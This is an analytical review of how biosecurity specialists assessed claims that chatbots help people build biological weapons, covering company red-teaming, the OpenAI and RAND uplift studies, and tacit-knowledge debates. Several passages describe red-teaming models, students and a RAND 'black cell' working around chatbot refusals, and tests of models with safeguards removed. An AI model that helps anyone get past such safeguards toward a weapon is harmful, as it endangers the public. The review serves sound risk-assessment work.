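# How biosecurity experts received AI companies' warnings about biological weapons

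## The warnings of 2023 and the first replies from specialists

Biological weapons use bacteria, viruses or toxins to cause disease or death. Several states developed them in the twentieth century, and an international treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, now bans them. Attacks by terrorists and lone individuals have been rare. According to The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), there have been a few dozen fairly small ones since 1970, including the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The article also reports that most experts still think a major catastrophe is unlikely. Since 2023 the heads of AI companies have warned that chatbots could make one more likely by enabling many more people to make biological weapons.

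Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text and produce text in reply. Much of the text they learn from is public, so a chatbot may explain something dangerous correctly and still help its user no more than a search engine would. Researchers use the word uplift for the extra ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what existing resources such as the internet provide. If two equally able people, one with a chatbot and one with a web browser, get equally far, the uplift is zero. In 2023 the companies relied mostly on red-teaming, in which testers play an adversary to find out what harmful help a model would give. Red-teaming can show what a model produces, but it doesn't measure uplift unless someone also attempts the same task without the model.

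The specialists who answered the companies came from two overlapping fields. Biosecurity specialists work on preventing deliberate or accidental harm from pathogens and toxins, and many are biologists, doctors or health-security analysts. Arms-control specialists study weapons programmes and the treaties against them. Some people belong to both fields, such as Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector whose firm tested Claude.

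### Amodei's testimony

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) put the misuse of biology among the AI risks that were two to three years away. He wrote that certain steps towards causing harm with biology involve knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI systems could supply this knowledge. They concluded that current systems could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years and saw "a substantial risk" that they could supply everything still missing "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

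This forecast covered mid-2025 to mid-2026 and assumed that progress would stay on trend and that nobody would restrain the models. The second assumption soon went unmentioned. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) shows Amodei omitting it when he gave the senators the forecast, although he went on to mention Anthropic's own safeguards. The research-policy outlet Science|Business also omitted it when reporting the warning. The press did report his comment on current systems. Bartz's Reuters article, *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack*, reported that Amodei said AI could not yet help to build a biological weapon.

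Amodei's rule of thumb for the pace of progress was to multiply the number of chips used to train a model by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips grows two- to fivefold a year, chip speed doubles every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency doubles every year, which together make roughly six- to twentyfold growth a year. These figures cover only the inputs to a model. Predicting from them that a model will supply a particular missing step in weapons production takes a further judgement, for which senators had to rely on findings that Anthropic did not publish. Amodei described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings. He wrote that officials who had already been briefed found the results disquieting.

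Anthropic published its own account, *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), a day later. It understandably withheld the details as highly sensitive, because a full record of what the model got right would be useful to an attacker. As a result, specialists outside the project could neither confirm nor refute the finding.

### The specialists behind the warning

Biosecurity specialists had helped to make the warning. They spent more than 150 hours questioning Anthropic's model through a private interface, without the monitoring that covers the public version. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge, seldom in most areas but more often in others, and that larger models were more capable. It concluded that a model without safeguards could let an attacker work faster than with the internet alone and do things that would otherwise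 be out of reach. The company thought both effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". Anthropic had not yet measured this uplift, and in the same post it listed a comparison with search engines among the experiments it still wanted to run.

Anthropic did not name its testers there. Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, identified them in the news outlet Semafor as Gryphon Scientific, Casagrande's biosecurity research firm, which later worked for OpenAI as well. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD*, gave the fullest public description of the work on 6 December 2023 to the AI Insight Forum, a Senate meeting on AI's gravest risks. His staff wrote several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge an attacker would have to close. They put each question to the model at least ten times,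 because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

Another of Gryphon's tests is more relevant to Amodei's extrapolation. With the developers' help, the team put more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to versions that simulated the models of several months or a year before. The older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande wrote that if Gryphon had done its study a year earlier, it would probably have judged the risk low, and that a year later it might have found models that could truly aid misuse. This is better evidence than a count of chips because it measures the models' relevant knowledge directly, but a comparison over a single year cannot show how long the improvement will last. Casagrande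 was "surprised and dismayed" by what the models could already do, and told Matsakis that they were developing "extremely, extremely fast".

Casagrande also acknowledged that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to establish how much a language model would help an attacker. The closest was a small experiment that the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, ran with Gryphon's help, in which teams planned an attack on paper. Teams with a language model did significantly better on the operational side of the plan than teams with only the internet, but there was no significant difference on the scientific side. Casagrande called the result preliminary because so few teams had taken part, and suggested that the models' errors or the participants' inexperience with chatbots might explain the scientific result.

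Some weeks before the hearing, academic researchers had independently reached similar worries. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), a paper from the University of Oxford, distinguished language models from biological design tools, which are specialised AI models that predict or design proteins and other biological parts. It argued that design tools would mainly increase the maximum possible harm, by letting sophisticated groups create agents worse than any in nature, while language models would make misuse easier for everyone. Sandbrink thought the risk from language models called for urgent action. The paper's boldest claim is that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could already provide information that "could have enabled historical biological weapons efforts to succeed". The evidence for this claim is weaker than its wording suggests. Sandbrink found that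 GPT-4 correctly described part of the production process that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had apparently misunderstood in the 1990s, and inferred that this "might have helped" the cult overcome an obstacle.

Sandbrink also suggested that chatbots might tempt more people to seek biological weapons merely by making them seem easier to get. Public warnings might have the same effect. By Sandbrink's account, al-Qaeda began serious work on anthrax only after American officials had spoken publicly about the danger of bioterrorism.

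In the same month, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced the example that politicians and journalists would cite most readily. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described how three groups of three or four people without a scientific background spent an hour trying to get chatbots to help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and gave guidance on how to obtain them. Kevin Esvelt, the genetic engineer who conceived the exercise, and his co-authors inferred that once scientists had credibly shown that a virus could cause a pandemic, chatbots would put it within reach of many people, including some who had hardly worked in a laboratory.

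The body of the paper is more guarded. Soice and colleagues granted that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process" of reliably starting a pandemic, which they attributed mostly to limited public knowledge about which viruses could cause one. They also called the work a qualitative classroom exercise and warned readers not to treat it as a rigorous experiment. There was no comparison group without chatbots, and participants could also use search engines, so the result does not show how much the chatbots added. No one attempted the laboratory work. Science|Business reported that two senators nevertheless cited the exercise when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to investigate whether AI could help create biological weapons.

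Esvelt then helped to stage a demonstration for the White House. According to The New York Times, he asked ChatGPT in 2023 to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave accurate instructions. He put the unassembled ingredients into test tubes and packed them in a box, which "a colleague" took to a White House meeting on biological risks. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that Casagrande walked onto the White House grounds with the box, so he was almost certainly the unnamed colleague. The two accounts disagree about who consulted the chatbot, since in Bloomberg Law's version it gave the recipe to Casagrande. Either way, the person asking was an expert who could recognise a right answer. The demonstration showed that such a person could gather the parts with a chatbot's advice, but not whether a novice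 could have done the same or turned the parts into a virus.

### The first doubts

Some specialists were unimpressed even before Amodei addressed the Senate. OpenAI had invited outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried...*, sought reactions for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who had tested the model for about ten hours, "didn't think it was that scary". Kahn had looked mainly at disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data, so her reaction is weak evidence about biology. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, came closer to what became the main objection. Lim was glad that OpenAI itself had described information as only one of several things needed to make a weapon, and saw little sign that GPT-4 could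 guide anyone through the scientific steps that come after obtaining the materials.

After the MIT exercise, Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) reported that many leaders in the life sciences saw the AI threat as a distraction from the ordinary failures of the COVID-19 response, such as the uneven distribution of vaccines.

By November the White House had issued an executive order on AI that addressed biological risks, and Matsakis asked people who study biological weapons whether the alarm was justified. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an arms-control specialist at George Mason University, has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes. She objected to the habit of projecting new technologies forward "as though their development was linear and straightforward", without considering the difficulties their users face. She said that each stage of making a weapon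 had required different, highly trained experts. An AI model might one day do some of their work, she said, but it could not replace tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and cannot get from written instructions.

Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that an attacker could hardly know in advance how a new pathogen would behave among people, since virologists around the world had studied COVID-19 intensively and still could not reliably predict the effect of each new strain. That uncertainty should deter a government or group that wants a predictable result, but it is less likely to deter a cult that would welcome any outbreak.

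Both of them argued from the practice of biology, and neither presented a test of a chatbot. Their profession was also divided. Montague's director, Tom Inglesby, had appeared before another Senate subcommittee a week earlier. In *Testimony of Tom Inglesby, MD* (2023), he cited Anthropic's warning, called the early technical studies that researchers had shown him "quite worrying", and asked Congress to require safety testing of the models. He agreed, however, that the risks needed more study.

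Alexander Titus, a biotechnology and AI researcher at the University of Southern California who had earlier led biotechnology work at the Department of Defense, addressed the same forum as Casagrande on the same day. Titus (2023), in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus, PhD*, acknowledged that every assessment he had seen indicated that language models could pull together information useful to an attacker. But each time he had asked the testers how much of that information was already on the internet, and to his knowledge nobody had made the comparison. Casagrande's small experiment with RAND was a first attempt at one, and both men agreed that a proper one was needed.

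Casagrande wanted concerted action before the next generation of models arrived, while Titus wanted Congress to set up baselines first. These would record how easily people can already find what a model tells them, and whether AI systems can generate wholly new biological sequences, so that later models could be compared against them. A false alarm could delay medicines and crops, and people would die from that too, while a false all-clear would let the technology advance with no way to measure its risks. The problem with waiting for baselines is that a measurement may be out of date within a year, as Casagrande's older models had shown.

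### Whether information was the barrier

The underlying disagreement was about why biological attacks had been so rare. According to Hendrix, Amodei in his spoken remarks called the scarcity of expert knowledge "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks". If that is right, a model that supplies the knowledge removes a protection, and red-teaming by experts is a sensible way to track the loss. But a chatbot that answered every question correctly could still add little to the risk if attackers had failed because they lacked practical skills and organisation.

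Stephanie Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disputed the premise on different grounds. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer on the tools of autumn 2023, Batalis judged that the barrier to scientific information was already low without AI, even for beginners, and that success also depended on hands-on production. *Biosecurity in the Age of AI*, a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, also found it unclear whether know-how from AI, combined with the tools then on sale, would be enough. Batalis and Amodei may have had different knowledge in mind. Batalis surveyed the concepts and techniques taught in school courses and online videos, along with the published literature that trained scientists use. Amodei meant specialised steps that, by his account, are in no textbook. Because Anthropic kept its findings private, outsiders could not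 check how many such steps there were or how much they mattered.

Whether missing information is the obstacle may also depend on the attacker. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists told Science|Business that an average person lacks laboratory know-how that takes years to acquire. Oliver Crook, who builds biological design tools at Oxford, was worried not about high-school students but about "people who are already PhD level scientists" who could now move into fields they had never trained in. Gryphon had found that the models could help experienced scientists with matters outside their training. Such people already have much of the practical skill, so missing information could well be what stops them. Sandbrink wrote that one of Aum Shinrikyo's attempts most likely failed because its lead scientist, a trained virologist, lacked the tacit knowledge to make a published procedure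 work. An AI assistant might have helped him to succeed eventually. But even Sandbrink left open whether instructions in words could do as much for someone with less laboratory experience.

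## OpenAI's study of January 2024 and how specialists read it

The comparison that Casagrande and Titus had both called for came within two months of their statements to the Senate. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published on 31 January 2024, describes an experiment in which 100 people worked on questions about making biological weapons. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. To OpenAI's knowledge, it was the largest test yet, with human participants, of what AI adds to the dangerous biological information people can find. The experiment used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so its results don't directly measure the effect of later chatbots.

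### The experiment

The participants were fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and fifty students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave 25 people in each group access to GPT-4. Each participant worked alone, under supervision, for up to five hours on five written tasks that covered the stages of making and using a biological weapon. Gryphon Scientific, which had earlier questioned Claude for Anthropic, wrote the tasks and the marking schemes. A Gryphon virologist marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the marks. Gryphon was not independent of the study, though, because Casagrande co-wrote it.

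The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. OpenAI gave the students only the ordinary model, and they spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals.

Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more than experts without it on a ten-point scale for accuracy, which measured whether an answer contained the key steps. Students gained 0.25 points. For completeness, or whether an answer included the necessary details, experts gained 0.82 points and students 0.41. OpenAI pointed out that part of the gain in completeness may only reflect wordier answers, because chatbots write at length while people searching the web do not note down everything they find. GPT-4 did not make participants faster or more inventive, and they did not find the tasks easier with it. OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift".

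The experiment cannot show whether chatbots help trained people more than beginners. The experts gained more than the students, but they also used a model that refused fewer requests. OpenAI also found the students, whose median age was 25, more experienced than it had intended, and it declined to compare the two groups. The study left open how much an unrestricted model would help an untrained attacker, which was the companies' main concern in their warnings.

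OpenAI, one of the companies that had issued the warnings, was surprised by how much dangerous material participants could find without AI. Because bioterrorism is still rare, it suspected that the real bottleneck was access to a laboratory or expertise in fields such as virology. Batalis had said much the same the previous autumn.

### The dispute over significance

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. That limit suits a single test, but OpenAI made 50 comparisons, across two groups, five tasks and five measures. If GPT-4 had made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would have been about a 92% chance that at least one appeared significant. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% limit by the number of comparisons, which gives a limit of 0.1% for each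 of the 50. After applying a correction of this kind, OpenAI found none of the gains significant.

The stricter limit also makes real effects harder to detect, as an illustrative calculation (not OpenAI's) shows. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with 25 people in each arm, using a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. The difference they need, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), is roughly (a + b) × √(2/25), where b is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection, and a is 1.64 for a 5% limit or 3.09 for a 0.1% limit. The required difference is about 0.7 standard deviations at 5% and about 1.1 at 0.1%. With the 0.1% limit, the test would miss a real effect of 0.7 standard deviations about three times in four.

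OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference would have been statistically significant.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, was among the first to publicly criticize the correction. He is not a biosecurity specialist, and his main objection was statistical. He argued that Bonferroni's method suits researchers who try many unrelated comparisons with no clear hypothesis, whereas the purpose of this study was to learn whether a chatbot makes people more accurate. He called the correction "needless and inappropriate" and thought OpenAI had underreported the risk, probably by accident.

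Marcus was right that a single question chosen in advance needs no correction for multiple comparisons. But OpenAI had listed accuracy as one of five measures, and its account doesn't show that it chose total accuracy as the deciding test before seeing the scores. Choosing that test afterwards would bring back some of the problem the correction is meant to prevent. Marcus wanted a follow-up with more experts and one test registered beforehand. The uncorrected result was still fair evidence that GPT-4 had helped a little, and correcting it did not show that GPT-4 hadn't helped.

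Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least eight out of ten with GPT-4 than without it, and he compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if the more skilled ones happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to do better on every task. He also cited one task on which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, against one of the 25 without. If five experts were going to reach it with or without GPT-4, at least four of them would land in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17% of the time.

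OpenAI shared part of the objection. It wanted the experiment to serve as a tripwire, an early sign that a model had become dangerous, and it wrote that for this purpose missing a real danger may be much worse than a false alarm. Standard statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms. But no significance threshold can show how much danger a gain of 0.88 points represents, and OpenAI admitted that it did not know how large an increase would matter. It treated a score of eight as concerning, and on almost every task more people reached that score with GPT-4, though again the differences were not statistically significant.

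### RAND's exercise of the same month

A few days earlier, RAND had published a null result of its own. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had twelve teams of three researchers play attackers. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for one of four imaginary groups, among them a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each group, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two chatbots, which RAND did not name. Seven weeks of teamwork resembles a real plot more closely than OpenAI's half-hour tasks, but the study produced only twelve plans to compare.

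Eight judges, two of them from Gryphon, scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Half judged the biology and half judged the operations, meaning the practical side of the attack. RAND combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so that a high score on one could not make up for a very low score on the other. A plan with 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations received a combined score of 2.37.

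Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. The gap of 0.22 points was far from significant, since chance would produce one at least as large 64% of the time if chatbots made no difference. No plan reached the range that RAND called satisfactory. Casagrande was probably referring to this exercise when he told the Senate of an advantage in operations, but the final scores did not bear that out. Teams with one of the two chatbots led on operations by 0.88 points, which was also not a significant difference.

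Mouton and colleagues estimated that, with only twelve plans, the smallest difference they could have detected was about one point. RAND's scale measured something different from OpenAI's, but a gain of the size that OpenAI saw among its experts could easily have gone unnoticed. Refusals also made the result harder to interpret. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it turned to Google instead, which means that RAND was testing the developer's safeguards along with the model's knowledge.

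The report states that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". It nevertheless concludes that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the chatbots of summer 2023, which is more than the exercise could establish. The teams without chatbots also did badly, and the report acknowledges that the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers.

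When the first teams struggled to get useful answers, RAND added a "black cell" of people who were skilled at getting past chatbots' safeguards but had no background in biology or operations. Their plan scored 5.24, the highest of any team. RAND judged from the chat logs that the team owed its biology score mainly to diligent reading of published research and did not rely on the chatbot for its central tactics. The plan's score is not strictly comparable with the others, because only four judges assessed it and they skipped the joint discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

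RAND also added two teams with little experience of either biology or chatbots. Both had access to a chatbot but came last and third from last. RAND inferred that the make-up of a team mattered more than access to a language model.

### Walsh's critique

Matthew Walsh (2024) examined the two studies together in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March and thought that both might have overstated their main conclusions. RAND had announced that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack", although its teams had only written plans. OpenAI had written of uplift in "biological threat creation", although its participants had only gathered information. A chatbot might improve a plan but be useless in the laboratory, or add nothing to a plan but still help someone work out why an experiment failed. Neither study tested whether chatbots help with laboratory work,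 which was not tested until a laboratory trial in 2026.

Walsh also thought the scoring hid partial success. In OpenAI's scheme, a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone with nearly everything right could score about as low as someone with nothing right. OpenAI reasoned that failing a basic step would prevent success at the rest. That makes sense for judging whether a person could finish a task, but not for measuring whether a chatbot brings people closer to finishing. RAND's judges likewise gave every plan low marks, and Walsh suspected the plans had failed for different reasons that would be worth comparing.

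According to OpenAI, each of the five tasks concerned a different process and a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn a complete route to any one weapon. Walsh's criticism that the study used a single threat scenario, which might not represent others, is therefore wrong as he put it. His broader worry about representativeness still applies, since five fixed tasks are a small sample and OpenAI could not be sure that they captured everything important. The precaution also created a limitation that Walsh did not mention. Unlike RAND's teams, OpenAI's participants did not have to carry one plan through from beginning to end.

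Walsh's last concern was that a perceived conflict of interest will linger if AI companies pay for studies of their own models. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, had already relayed Gizmodo's view that the company wanted to calm policymakers. OpenAI was open about the footnote and the study's limitations, which counts against deliberate concealment, and even Marcus did not allege that. But OpenAI still chose the analysis and wrote the headline. Walsh saw no easy remedy, because independent researchers may not get access to unreleased or modified models such as the one OpenAI gave its experts.

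### What the null results meant for policy

In April the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy institute, took the two studies as proof that the alarm had been hype. ITIF's *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* described an "about-face" among experts and warned against premature regulation. It argued that a ban on openly released language models, which some experts had proposed, would have been a severe overreaction. ITIF preferred to strengthen existing biosecurity rules, which apply regardless of the technology an attacker uses.

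ITIF had a point against people who spoke as if chatbots were already making mass attacks easy. But the results could not refute Amodei's forecast, which was about the models of 2025 and 2026. Both he and his critics would have expected GPT-4 to have a small or undetectable effect.

The reversal was also smaller than ITIF suggested. As evidence, ITIF quoted the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up, as finding that language models do not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon. The quoted sentence begins "At this time" and comes from *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a staff paper that did not necessarily represent the commission's official position. The staff then urged developers to think about guardrails before the models became more sophisticated.

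Esvelt, whose class at MIT had done much to spread the alarm, accepted the null results two days after OpenAI published its study. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology on behalf of SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, that current models "do not seem to significantly increase biological risk" but "are advancing rapidly". They wanted developers to test every new frontier model before release, including versions without safeguards. They also asked for measures that register gradual improvement, because a crude pass mark can make a new ability seem to appear suddenly.

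Other specialists also held to their demands. On 9 April, three weeks before ITIF's article, four biosecurity organisations asked for mandatory testing. In *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options*, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers screen highly capable models for pandemic-level risks before releasing them. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists, one of the four organisations, had stressed in 2023 that laboratory know-how takes many years to acquire. Specialists could evidently doubt what a novice could do with a chatbot and still want the models tested.

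The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, also revised its view of the current danger that spring but remained concerned about the future. Its paper *Reassessing AI and Biorisk* concluded that "today's chatbots are not clearly a biosecurity threat". It noted a similar trial by Anthropic, in which people using Claude 3 models without safeguards were slightly more accurate and efficient, though not by enough to trigger the company's internal review. Two company trials had now found small gains with models that did not refuse, while RAND had found none with chatbots that still had their safeguards.

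The cautious reading held through 2024. In August CNAS (2024), a security think tank, judged that AI's help was still marginal but might soon grow, especially in troubleshooting failed experiments. In December a review of the research, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), found no immediate risk from current models but judged many of the studies speculative or methodologically weak. A year later, in RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about newer models. They argued that safety assessments had created a false sense of security, partly by assuming that the need for tacit knowledge would keep weapons out of reach.

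## The case from weapons history that the warnings are exaggerated

Brent and McKelvey were disputing the assumption, drawn from research on past weapons programmes, that attackers need skills they cannot get from text. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, one of its main defenders, had told Semafor in 2023 that AI could not replace tacit knowledge. She set out her full reasoning in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. Since the 1980s, she wrote, people have expected one technology after another, including DNA synthesis, the gene-editing tool CRISPR and now AI, to put biological weapons within reach of the untrained. But in the programmes she studied, access to technology was less of an obstacle than building up skill, making the parts of the work fit together and adapting existing methods to their own laboratories.

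### From instructions to a weapon

A protocol, or written laboratory procedure, contains only what its authors could put into words. They may not have noticed some of what they know, such as a way of handling samples that affects the result. They also wrote it for their own laboratory, and differences in water, equipment or materials can make it fail in another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore thinks detailed instructions are never enough on their own, whether they come from a journal or a chatbot.

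Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it and sent samples and extensive protocols to a production plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not make the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant then took three more years of experiments. Production took five years to achieve in total, and the finished weapon differed from the Russian original. She says that producing the Soviet smallpox weapon also required its designers on site.

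Stepnogorsk is strong evidence that documents alone are not enough to make a weapon, because a state facility with its own personnel had the documents and still failed. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the visiting scientists could do something documents cannot, which is answer questions about why an experiment went wrong, and a language model can now do some of that. The scientists also worked at the bench with their colleagues, which a model cannot do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not say how much of their help was of each kind. The plant was also trying to produce a weapon for an army, which is harder than what a small group might attempt.

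The next premise is that people who work together on a project build up shared knowledge that none of them fully has, and that much of it disappears when they separate. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that "no single individual can possess all forms of tacit knowledge", although a project needs all of them. Most secret programmes are at a further disadvantage because they begin with little expertise, and the ways they organise themselves to avoid detection make learning harder.

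To make a weapon, a group that had grown a pathogen would still have to process it, produce enough of it and find a way to spread it. These stages must also fit together, because a living agent can become contaminated or lose its properties between them. Both the American and the Soviet programmes had agents that failed partway through. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that most assessments of AI cover only the first stage, where a lone actor or small group designs an agent, and so miss most of the difficulty.

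She would therefore strengthen export controls and add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention before regulating AI. Export controls force a secret programme to assemble equipment from mismatched sources, and even the prospect of an inspection can make it stop work or move.

In 2024 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a similar argument in an article sponsored by the US State Department. Argentina's defence university, UNDEF, has reposted it in English under the Spanish title *El desinterés y la exageración confunden los riesgos reales de las armas*. The article warned against both apathy and hyperbole. It accepted that chatbots might make dangerous knowledge easier for non-experts to reach, but held that much or all of this knowledge was already online and that AI in its current form was unlikely to increase the use of biological weapons in the next few years. It argued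 that handling pathogens was harder than obtaining them, because living organisms behave unpredictably and people learn to manage them only through long trial and error. It proposed that governments, independent experts or a scientific body within the Biological Weapons Convention assess the risk in a structured way. Although the article judged only the chatbots of 2024, its point about living organisms applies to later models too.

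In an article for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University called AI a possible concern for weapons development but said "that possibility remains distant". Her article is mostly about using AI to detect weapons programmes. She argued that AI works with data that people can quantify or codify, so it cannot assess the tacit side of weapons work and is poor at inferring intent. This is a good reason to distrust an AI system's apparent detection of a secret programme, but it doesn't show how much a chatbot could help the people running one.

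### Why attacks are rare

Other sceptics argue from attackers' motives. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, by Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, reports on interviews with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. They regard biological weapons as bad weapons because an attacker cannot time or aim a virus, and vaccinating one's own side would give the plan away. Someone who wants to do harm will nearly always find a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack cheaper and more predictable. AI also makes several of these alternatives easier, so it may not make biology any more attractive by comparison.

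The scholar Michelle Bentley believes that a taboo has also kept states from using the biological weapons they possessed. According to an article in War on the Rocks that discusses her view, disgust, treaty norms and the risk of infecting one's own side still deter rational actors, but her analysis is outdated in some critical ways.

Many trained people could presumably do harm and don't. Stephanie Batalis made this point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year. But specialists disagree widely about how many people could misuse a viral genome. Olvera asked two of them for rough estimates. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number in American universities at 6,000 to 10,000. Michael Montague, one of the sceptics of 2023, arrived at 40 to 70 people. He started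 with 400,000 to 700,000, including staff in industry, and assumed that one in ten had the necessary specialist knowledge, one in ten laboratories had the right equipment, and one person in a hundred could work unsupervised for long enough.

The rarity of attacks cannot fully support both sceptical arguments at once. If Sharkey is right, thousands of people already have the ability and do not use it, so motive must be the main restraint. But if hardly anyone has the ability, as Montague argues, a technology that spread it could remove much of what now prevents attacks.

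Ability still matters even if few people want to attack. The expected number of attempts is roughly the number of people able to make one multiplied by the share of them who would try. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people are able and one in a million of them would try in a given year, which gives 0.005 attempts a year. If AI raised the number of able people to 50,000 and their motives were the same, there would be 0.05 attempts a year, which is still small but ten times as many. Amodei worries that the newly able people would have different motives. In an essay that Transformer quotes, he feared what AI would do for "malicious (but otherwise average) people", who today seldom have a scientist's training.

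Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, accepts that intent is an important barrier, but he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that low intent is not zero intent. He pointed to the Soviet programme, which very likely produced large quantities of smallpox for use in a major war, and to Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, some of whose known mistakes a chatbot could now help correct. He also cited Senate testimony by Jeff Alstott, formerly of RAND, that classified records contain evidence of a desire to use biological weapons strategically. Outsiders cannot check that evidence, and the public record is too thin to settle the matter. Batalis told Transformer that there have been so few attacks that nobody can say whether a lack of knowledge prevented more.

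### Putting skill into words

The most direct challenge to the tacit-knowledge argument came in spring 2025, when SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test. Respondents read descriptions of virology experiments that went wrong, often with a photograph, and identify the cause. According to Moulange, a question may offer ten answers, one to five of them correct, and respondents earn a mark only if they find every correct answer. Expert virologists who answered questions only in their own fields averaged 22%. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 45%, and the best teams of experts about 40%. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts in their own specialties.

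Jasper Götting, who worked on the test at SecureBio, told Transformer that the result had shocked his team. He concluded that people call such knowledge tacit because they are "unable to hold all these disparate pieces of information" in mind without years of experience to connect them, but a language model can hold them. Moulange, too, thought the result disproved the claim that AI could never overcome the tacit-knowledge barrier. He complained that many security specialists who still rely on that claim have never heard of the test.

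The test is some evidence that a failed experiment can be diagnosed through text. But an expert had already noticed the problem, chosen what to describe and written the question. A novice at the bench would have to do all that before a model could help. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly observed that benchmarks built on pictures selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. Moulange also acknowledged that a written test can hardly cover physical skills such as using a pipette.

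Brent and McKelvey described how Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who carried out a bombing in 2011, made explosives without scientific training. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains that he relied heavily on online sources and repeatedly solved unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey judged his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work animal viruses require. They then questioned three language models from 2024 and found that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus from synthetic DNA.

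Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work without a teacher. But explosives do not mutate or die in storage, so his case is weak evidence that an amateur could overcome the biological difficulties Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. The evidence from the models consists of conversations, which can show that a model gives accurate guidance but not that a novice could succeed with it.

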